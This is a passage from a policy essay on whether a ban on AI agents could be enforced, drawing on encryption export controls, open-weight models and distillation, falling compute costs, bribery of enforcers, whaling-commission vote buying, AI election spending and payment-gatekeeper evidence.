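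In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. He hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged companies to give the government access to the plain text of messages. Other people put PGP on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Even a conviction would not have removed the copies already on people's computers, though it might have frightened other programmers.

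The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its medium. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing that code. PGP's supporters used this gap by printing the program's source code as books and shipping them to Europe, where volunteers scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the software.

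Companies that wanted to sell abroad usually had to weaken their products. The government readily approved 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the weaker version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 1997 a student at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

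The government also tried to replace strong encryption with encryption it could read. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies held the keys. Each call carried a block of data that identified the key police should request. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. A user could try up to 65,536 fake blocks until the chip accepted one, then use the government's encryption to talk in secret. In any case, almost nobody outside the government bought the chip.

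### What broke the controls

Foreign companies could write encryption software too. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, at least 167 of them strong. An Australian programmer had written a free library for securing web traffic that developers everywhere could use. The export ban kept American companies out of part of this market, but people abroad could still get strong encryption.

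Online shopping and banking made the ban more expensive. Before the web, the main customers for encryption were governments, banks and a few enthusiasts. By the late 1990s every online shop needed it, which gave software companies a strong commercial reason to lobby against the rules.

Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence amounted to censorship. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges on an appeals panel. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the court never settled the question.

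The government retreated in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

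It's hard to say which pressure mattered most. The government announced its final retreat four months after losing in the appeals court, but it had already been loosening the rules for years, mostly in ways that helped banks and software companies.

### What the controls achieved

The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption. Anyone who wanted PGP could get it, but most people used whatever came with their browser or email program, and companies with offices and shareholders obeyed the law. Many Americans also ended up with the browser that had weak encryption because it was easier to download. As a result, intelligence agencies could probably read more traffic for most of the 1990s. A ban on agents could similarly keep them out of mainstream products, even if enthusiasts kept running them.

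The weakened versions did harm long after the rules had changed. Many web servers still supported export-grade encryption because nobody had removed it. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone on the network changed a browser's opening message into a request for an export-grade key. The server then sent a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could break that key with about $100 of rented computing. About a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including some run by the US government.

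### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download and run it. Some developers attach licences that require large businesses to get a separate agreement or prohibit certain uses, but courts have tested few of these terms (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). A licence would probably not deter someone who was already breaking a criminal law.

A company that keeps its weights private can still withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. No order could disable the copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

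Open models are also close behind the best private ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date of each open release with the date a private model first reached the same score. The gap was roughly two to six months for several leading releases, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, when its weights came out in November 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at about four and a half months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The true gap may be wider because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Open models can already do agents' work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

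Two of the pressures that ended the encryption controls have therefore returned. The leading open models come from abroad, and American companies depend on them. When politicians considered restrictions after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, dozens of technology companies signed a letter against curbs on open models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also denied wanting a ban, though he warned that open models are hard to monitor and called for mandatory safety tests of all models. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary reviews of advanced AI.

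Court rulings are harder to predict because Bernstein's argument relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The practice is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading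 model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that they made millions of requests to American models and received billions of tokens (pieces of text). To get around blocks on Chinese users, they allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route whenever an American company cut one off.

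The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but some details give reason for caution. The document lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was released until later in 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around June 9, 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Moonshot therefore had less than eight weeks to collect and use the data, and Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 for part of that time. Either distillation works very quickly or Fable 5 contributed only the last improvements. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms.

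American AI companies had strong commercial reasons to stop the copying and saw every request, but they still couldn't prevent it. The agencies now advise them to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. As of October, the US had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

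An agent ban would leave distillation possible, because lawful AI services would still answer questions. According to the agencies, DeepSeek's targets already included "agentic functions". Somebody could ask a lawful service to plan and carry out thousands of bounded tasks, then train an illegal agent on the results. But limits on the strongest services would also slow the open models, because developers who depend on distillation would make less progress if the leading companies stopped improving their models.

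### Why AI is still harder to spread than encryption

The strongest AI models are too large to run on an ordinary personal computer, as PGP did in 1991. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, its weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 13 of them just to load the model. Thirteen chips cost $390,000 at the $30,000 each that Chinese universities paid. Many people could afford to rent such a machine, but few could hide thousands of them. Training a leading model takes far more hardware, and most of that hardware is in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

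Hardware also limits the number of agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated from expected memory-chip shipments that the AI hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Violators who obtained 1% of that hardware could run 19 million agents on the cheaper model. The earlier figure of 220,000 may therefore be far too low, because it was calculated using a whole H100 for each agent and only the chips in use at the end of 2025.

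### How falling costs weaken a ban

The hardware barrier shrinks as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score and slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

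Other measures give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts the listed prices of thousands of models for quality and finds that they fell by only about half each year. The table applies three of these rates to a capability that costs $1 million a year to run today.

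| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until a tenth of today's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $77,000 | $460 | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | $213,000 | $9,600 | 18 months |
| About 2-fold (Zhu) | $482,000 | $112,000 | 38 months |

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens per task. People run agents to complete tasks, so the higher rates may exaggerate how quickly agents are getting cheaper. Prices can also fall because companies accept smaller profits, which doesn't reduce the number of chips an agent needs. But better hardware and software do reduce it, and small models are improving too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card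 are a year or less behind the leading models.

Lawful services get cheaper too. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that this makes open models less of a threat to the leading companies, since customers can get the same performance from those companies for less. Our spare-parts company would save on computing whether or not it obeyed the ban, so cheaper AI alone would not increase its gain from using an agent. It would mainly allow violations by people who couldn't afford an agent before, and make all violators harder to find.

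Whether an old copy of an agent remains dangerous depends on what made it dangerous. If the danger comes from being more capable than the systems that defend against it, the copy may become harmless as lawful services improve. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, almost anyone will eventually be able to afford an agent that reaches it. The Epoch Brief describes a test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security patches that had not yet reached users, so faster patching would help against that kind of attack, but defenders may have no similar remedy for other kinds.

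A ban that relied on watching large computers would also have to keep lowering its threshold. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 chips today and inspectors watch every site with at least that many. If the hardware an agent needs falls 4.7-fold a year, inspectors would have to watch sites with as few as 213 chips after one year and 10 after three. They would start with a limited number of data centres and end up inspecting universities, hospitals and ordinary offices, nearly all of which would be using their computers lawfully.

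## How do the profits of a banned trade corrupt or capture its enforcers?

The more sites inspectors have to watch, the more officials a violator can try to bribe. The owner of an illegal agent might pay an inspector who finds it millions of dollars to keep quiet. Companies and governments can also influence enforcement lawfully, by funding election campaigns, hiring former officials or giving aid to countries that vote with them. This is usually called capture, which means bending an enforcement or rule-making body to the interests of those it should restrain.

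### What it costs to keep an officer honest

In the model of Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, officers stay honest if they have enough to lose. In a simple version, an officer earns a wage w, could earn v in another job, and receives an offer of a bribe b. An officer who refuses keeps w. If the officer accepts, there is a chance q that superiors find out, confiscate the bribe and dismiss the officer, who then earns v. Otherwise the officer keeps both the wage and the bribe. Refusing pays at least as well if

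w ≥ (1 − q)(w + b) + qv

which simplifies to

w ≥ v + b(1 − q)/q

Suppose the bribe is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The officer's job must then pay $4 million more than another job would to offset the bribe. Accepting brings an 80% chance of gaining $1 million, worth $800,000 on average, and a 20% chance of losing the extra $4 million, which costs $800,000 on average.

| Chance of getting caught | Extra pay needed to offset a $1 million bribe |
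|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million |
| 20% | $4 million |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 80% | $250,000 |

An agency could spread the $4 million over a career, at $200,000 a year for 20 years if we ignore interest. But an officer with one year left would lose only $200,000, so a safer option would be to promise the whole $4 million as a pension that officers forfeit if the agency dismisses them. An officer who took a $1 million bribe would then risk the full sum in any year, so one pension would deter such bribes throughout a career. For 500 inspectors who each serve 20 years, the pensions would cost an average of $100 million a year, about half the 2025 budget of the bureau that enforces US chip controls.

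Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the money by charging officers a fee when they join, though few recruits could raise $4 million. They also proposed giving enforcers a share of the compensation that violators pay. This would reward inspectors for reporting violations, but it might also reward false reports.

The threat of prison reduces the extra pay needed to keep an officer honest. If the officer considers a likely sentence as bad as losing $3 million, the premium falls from $4 million to $1 million. Agencies also use cheaper methods that make bribery harder to arrange or easier to discover. Rotating inspectors every few months forces a violator to approach a new one, who may be honest. If inspectors work in pairs, the violator has to pay both, and either can report the other. Rewards for informants increase what the violator must pay to keep people quiet about the bribe, including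 the violator's own staff.

### Heavier penalties can mean larger bribes

Our online spare-parts company would gain $0.9 million a year by secretly running an agent, so with a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty had to exceed $9 million to deter it. But if the inspector who discovers the agent will keep quiet for $1 million, the expected cost of discovery falls to $0.1 million a year, and the company again profits from breaking the ban.

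Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* explains that bribery weakens deterrence because a bribe costs less than the penalty it replaces, and that the state may be unable to make up the difference with a heavier penalty. One reason is that violators can't pay more than they own. A heavier penalty also increases what they will pay to avoid it. A company facing a $9 million fine might offer an inspector almost that much, and an inspector with a 20% chance of being caught taking the bribe would need $36 million in extra pay to refuse it. In the version of our example where delay is costly and the fine is $51 million, the inspector would need $204 million.

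Polinsky and Shavell think punishing bribery can be worthwhile even when the state can't stop it. The violator then has to pay the bribe and also risk a penalty for bribery, which together may deter some violations.

### Bribes backed by threats

Criminal groups can also threaten officers who refuse their money. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both bribes and threats to influence officials. The title means "silver or lead", or a bribe or a bullet.

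We can add a threat to the wage formula. Suppose that an officer who refuses the bribe will suffer harm that he or she would pay T to avoid. The condition for honesty becomes

w ≥ v + (b(1 − q) + T)/q

If T is $1 million and the other numbers stay the same, the extra pay needed rises from $4 million to $9 million. The threat adds more to the required pay than the bribe does because an enforcer who refuses is certain to be harmed, while one who accepts has only a 20% chance of being dismissed.

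Dal Bó and colleagues focus mainly on who chooses to hold office. Threats make office less attractive, and capable people with good alternatives are the most likely to stay away. Their model therefore predicts more corruption and less able officials where threats are easy to make, and more corruption where officials have discretion over more resources.

A group can also threaten an official with a false criminal accusation instead of violence. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore conclude that legal immunity, which people often see as a shield for corrupt politicians, can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because it removes this threat.

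Higher pay may also put officials in more danger. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminals also used more violence against them. Most of the improvement came from politicians behaving differently in office, with little sign that the pay had attracted better candidates.

AI companies seem unlikely to shoot inspectors, but they could sue them personally or hire investigators to look into their private lives. A government secretly running agents could threaten inspectors' relatives.

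### The US Prohibition service

The best figures on a corrupted enforcement agency come from the American ban on alcohol, which began in 1920. A government commission under George Wickersham reported on the ban's enforcement in 1931. In *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, the commission counted 17,972 appointments to the Prohibition service up to June 1930 and 1,604 dismissals for cause, or about one dismissal for every 11 appointments. The causes included bribery, extortion, theft, forgery, perjury and breaking the alcohol laws.

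| Year to June | Staff | Dismissed for cause | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,285 | 194 | 8.5% |
| 1923 | 3,288 | 197 | 6.0% |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 182 | 5.1% |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 196 | 4.9% |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 98 | 2.3% |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9% |

The commission warned that these figures cover only the offences that superiors discovered and could prove. If superiors caught one offender in four, about 6,400 employees would have broken the rules, more than a third of everyone appointed. The figures also leave out the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and local police.

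Prohibition officers had little to lose by taking bribes. In July 1920 most of them earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. Deterring one of them from taking a $1,000 bribe with a 20% chance of getting caught would have required $4,000 in extra pay, at least twice his salary. The jobs didn't last long either. About 40% of the enforcement staff had to be replaced in an average year, and 96% in 1921. Some districts changed their chief every six months.

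Recruitment was also poor. In 1927 Congress put the service under civil service rules, and 59% of the enforcement staff who took the qualifying exam failed it. The service began training its officers that year, and by 1930 it paid new ones $2,300.

The share of staff dismissed then fell by more than half. Better recruits and higher pay may explain this, but the exam may also have removed many dishonest officers without anyone recording a dismissal for cause, and supervisors may have looked less hard for misconduct. The commission thought that the service had improved and that prosecutors and judges trusted it more. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Wickersham Commission*, the commission recommended keeping the ban and spending more on enforcement, but the country repealed the ban in 1933.

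### Corruption at the top

Rotation and paired inspectors offer little protection if the person who assigns the inspectors is corrupt. Genaro García Luna was Mexico's secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012 and ran the federal police during the government's campaign against drug cartels. In February 2023 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to traffic cocaine. Prosecutors said he had taken millions of dollars from the Sinaloa cartel in exchange for safe passage for its drugs and information about police operations and rival cartels. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. García Luna denied the charges, and much of the evidence came from former traffickers cooperating with prosecutors.

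A police force that protects one cartel can still arrest many members of rival cartels, so its record of arrests and seizures may look impressive. An AI inspectorate could similarly shut down a dozen illegal agents while protecting the company that paid it.

Private employees enforce bans too. US chip controls depend partly on sellers' staff to turn away suspicious customers, yet prosecutors in the Supermicro case have charged some of the company's own employees. The estimated markup on the servers in that case was at least $1.25 billion, and 1% of that would be $12.5 million, enough to tempt many employees in their position.

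### Aid and votes in the whaling commission

A government can weaken an international ban without bribing inspectors if it wins over enough of the countries that vote on the rules. Any country can join the International Whaling Commission, for example, for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. Membership grew from 40 countries in 1991 to 70 in 2006, and the new members on the pro-whaling side included landlocked Mongolia and Mali.

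In *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, Dippel (2015) tested whether Japan rewarded such countries with foreign aid. He counted a country as part of the pro-whaling bloc if it voted with Japan on more than 75% of proposals in a year. He then compared each country's aid before and after it joined the bloc, from Japan and from three donors that opposed whaling, the United States, Britain and France. Including the other donors kept him from mistaking a general rise in aid, such as after a disaster, for a Japanese reward. He also allowed for changes in population, income, trade and how often the country agreed with each donor at the United Nations.

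Japanese aid to countries that joined the bloc was about $9 per person higher one year after they joined and $18 higher from the second year on. It had not risen before they joined. The increase is large, since Japan gave the average recipient about $7 per person, but it costs Japan little because many of the countries are tiny. An island with 100,000 people would get an extra $1.8 million a year.

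Aid from the anti-whaling donors fell by a similar amount, but it had begun to fall three or four years before countries joined. When Dippel allowed for that trend in his full sample, the fall after joining disappeared. Japan may have found it easier to recruit countries that were already losing aid from elsewhere.

The evidence on Japan is good but not conclusive. A government that was growing closer to Japan for other reasons might have received more aid and also changed its votes. Carter and Stone (2010) describe this problem in research on the United Nations, where aid and votes could be linked simply because donors prefer like-minded countries. Dippel's result also depends heavily on a few Caribbean islands. *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolsak 2007) had earlier examined Japanese aid and whaling votes. Dippel reran that analysis and another study's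 with standard statistical safeguards, and neither result held up.

*The Dirty Work-Hypothesis* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2019) found that American allies received more US aid when they voted with the United States in the UN Security Council. The paper argues that the US rewards less popular governments through the International Monetary Fund, where American voters are less likely to notice.

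Japan's new allies helped it pass a declaration in favour of whaling in 2006, but they never came close to the two-thirds majority needed to end the moratorium. A similar rule could protect an AI treaty, though it would also make the treaty harder to strengthen as technology changed. Without such a rule, buying enough votes could be very cheap. At Dippel's rate, extra aid to 30 countries with 100,000 people each would cost $54 million a year, while a large economy might gain trillions from agents in RAND's model. Dippel suggests requiring a majority of the world's population as well as a majority of countries. That would stop anyone from winning with the votes of small islands alone, but it would give more power to large countries, some of which may want agents most.

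### AI money in the 2026 US elections

Companies can also try to choose the lawmakers who write a ban and set its enforcement budget. In the United States they do this partly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

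The AI super PAC network got little for its money in the November midterms. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." In an earlier New York primary, it had spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law. Bores lost, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

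In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear the industry less as a result and thinks a strong AI law is now much more likely. Hashim counts South Carolina as the only competitive general-election race the network entered, but Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts three and says the network lost them all.

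Democrats won by wide margins that year, so many of the Republicans the network backed might have lost anyway. Gage gives the same warning about groups that campaigned against the industry's allies. All 11 candidates they targeted lost, but most were Republicans.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores. By Gage's count, groups in favour of more regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. The pro-industry groups might have achieved more if their opponents had had less money, and a ban that hurt every AI company could unite the industry.

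Super PACs can also gain influence without changing any election results. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spends fairly small sums in many races that its favoured candidates are almost certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and makes the PAC look powerful. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry's methods, and notes that such spending continues after elections as lobbying. The lobbying may matter more for a ban, because few voters would notice a cut in the budget for inspectors or a slightly wider definition of an AI service.

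### Inspectors who could work for the companies they inspect

Telling an illegal agent from a lawful service would take skills that AI companies pay very well for, so v in the wage formula would be high. Suppose a government pays an inspector $200,000 and an AI company would pay the same person $1 million. Dismissal would then be no punishment unless it also ruined the inspector's chances in the industry.

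A company could also reward a lenient inspector with a job a few years later. This is usually legal, and nobody may have mentioned it, so the chance of punishment is close to zero. As q approaches zero, the extra pay needed to offset the reward grows without limit. Governments can bar inspectors from joining the industry for some time after they leave, but a two-year wait would cost our inspector up to $2 million in lost pay, and many good candidates would refuse to become inspectors. However, an inspector who hopes for an industry job may want to show skill by finding violations that others have missed.

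Seized agents would also tempt enforcers. When a police officer steals cocaine from an evidence room, less remains than was recorded. An inspector could copy an agent's weights without changing the original, so the theft would be much harder to discover.

The government might also want agents for itself. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably ask for exemptions, and the inspectorate might want agents to help it search for violations. If the ministry that supervised the inspectors also ran exempted agents, it would have a reason to keep the inspectors out of its own data centres. Soviet whaling inspectors worked for a ministry with a similar conflict of interest.

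### What has kept some enforcers honest

Some agencies have become much more honest while the trades they police stayed illegal and profitable. In the early 1970s, organised groups of Hong Kong police officers collected regular payments from illegal gambling, drug and vice businesses. In 1974 the government set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption, which reported directly to the governor and had no ties to the police. It investigated so many officers that some stormed its offices in 1977, and the governor responded with a partial amnesty. The commission survived, and organised bribery in the police largely disappeared. The commission's independence was probably essential, because a unit inside the police would have answered to some of the people it was investigating.

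Careful selection can keep a small unit honest within a corrupt agency. ATF's *Bureau of Prohibition U.S. Department of Justice 1930-1933*, an official history, credits Eliot Ness's specially trained team with damaging Al Capone's business in Chicago. Its members became famous as the "Untouchables" because they refused bribes. But Ness needed only a handful of people, and an inspectorate watching thousands of computers would need many more.

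Other bodies are set up so that bribing any one official achieves less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, sends samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so the analysts don't know which site they are testing. The CFC-11 violators would also have had trouble bribing the scientists who exposed them, because research groups in several countries measured the gas and could check one another's results.

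Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI agents could use some of these methods. If a whaling observer looked away, the evidence could be lost overboard, but a data centre can send identical copies of its records to teams in several countries. A violator would then have to bribe every team that might notice the agent, or falsify the records before anyone copied them.

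## Can banks, payment firms and cloud providers do the policing?

Anyone who runs an illegal agent has to buy or rent computing power and usually has to take payments. A law could make the firms that provide these services responsible for refusing violators, so government inspectors wouldn't have to find every illegal agent themselves. Lawyers call such firms gatekeepers. Banks already have this role against money launderers, and chip sellers have it under US export controls.

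### Why punish a firm that didn't commit the offence?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit an offence nor mainly benefit from it, but who could prevent it. An accountant who can refuse to approve a client's false accounts is an example. Kraakman thought this works under four conditions:

- the offence is serious, and practical penalties on the offenders don't deter it;
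- the gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to refuse;
- they can reliably stop the offence, even if the offender looks for another supplier;
- the law can get them to detect offenders at a reasonable cost.

A smaller penalty can deter gatekeepers because they gain less from the offence. Suppose our online spare-parts company ran its illegal agent on rented computers. With a 10% chance of getting caught, deterring the company took a penalty of more than $9 million, or $51 million where delay is costly. The company pays its cloud provider $1 million a year. If a fifth of that is profit, the provider gains only $200,000 by keeping the customer, and with the same chance of getting caught, a penalty of just over $2 million would persuade it to refuse.

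The company could share its gain by offering the provider twice the normal price. The provider's profit would then rise to $1.2 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $12 million. The calculation also assumes that the provider knows what its customer is doing. If it doesn't, the threat of a penalty will make it spend money on checks or turn away lawful customers who look risky.

Governments can already punish the offenders and their companies, so a rule for gatekeepers is only worth having if it makes deterrence cheaper overall. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that this is very hard to show.

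### Three banks behind most of the spam

The best evidence for gatekeepers comes from the trade in drugs, fake watches and pirated software advertised through spam email. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders to find out who was behind the sites. They got bank details for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam. This figure assumes that all the sites in one sales network used the same bank, which was almost always true of the sites the researchers bought from.

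Few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly take such customers. A seller who lost an account needed at least five days, and often much longer, to open another, and had to leave money with the new provider as security. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new.

Web hosting was also concentrated, but it was not a bottleneck. One Romanian company ran over 10% of the spammers' web servers, but thousands of others offered hosting, some for as little as $30 a month, and spammers could also use millions of hacked computers. The number of firms that serve violators today therefore matters less than how many others would accept them as customers, and how quickly.

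Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks should refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. The American banks could do this without the cooperation of Azerbaijan or Latvia, because most of the spammers' customers were in the West and paid by Visa or Mastercard.

### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and companies whose products were being counterfeited began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' bank accounts. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years and made 429 successful purchases. Most of the reported accounts disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a network after one of its accounts went out of use, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

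| | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but did not clearly put pharmacies out of business, since purchases failed slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Software sellers did worse, though the 38% figure represents only 6 accounts out of 16. Messages on sellers' forums support the idea that most of the software trade closed down. One large software company had complained about every account it could find, so any bank that took on a software seller could expect trouble within weeks.

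Moving to another bank was expensive too. Banks typically held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million. One person in the pharmacy trade complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

The surviving sellers got around the checks in several ways. Two software networks kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint. Some pharmacies demanded photo ID to keep out investigators, but this also put off real customers, and one advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through. Sellers also mislabeled their card payments, which carry a code for the type of business. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right code. After Visa announced stricter treatment of those codes, sellers began to pass off drug sales as groceries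 or cosmetics, and by mid-2012 nearly 70% of the codes were wrong.

### Online gambling after 2006

The US Congress tried a similar approach to online gambling in October 2006. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act prohibited gambling companies from accepting payments for illegal online bets and told regulators to make banks and card networks block them. PartyGaming, a large London-listed poker company, left the American market at once, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day.

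Its privately owned rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took over many of its customers. According to an indictment announced in April 2011, the two companies disguised bets as purchases from fake online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. When banks noticed, the companies' agents allegedly persuaded a few small, struggling banks to process the payments knowingly, in one case in return for a $10 million investment. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

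The payment law quickly drove out companies with shareholders and reputations to protect, but the biggest of the rest stayed until a criminal case forced them out nearly five years later. Other foreign sites still take American bets, many of them in cryptocurrency.

### How money-laundering rules work

Money laundering means making criminal income look lawful. Most countries' rules against it follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989. A bank has to:

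1. identify each customer, including the people who really own a company;
2. monitor payments for anything that doesn't fit what it knows about the customer;
3. report suspicious activity to a government office without telling the customer;
4. freeze money when the authorities order it or the owner is on a sanctions list.

If a small café says it earns $20,000 a month and then deposits $200,000 in cash, the bank's software should raise an alert. An employee then decides whether to report the deposit. American institutions sent about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

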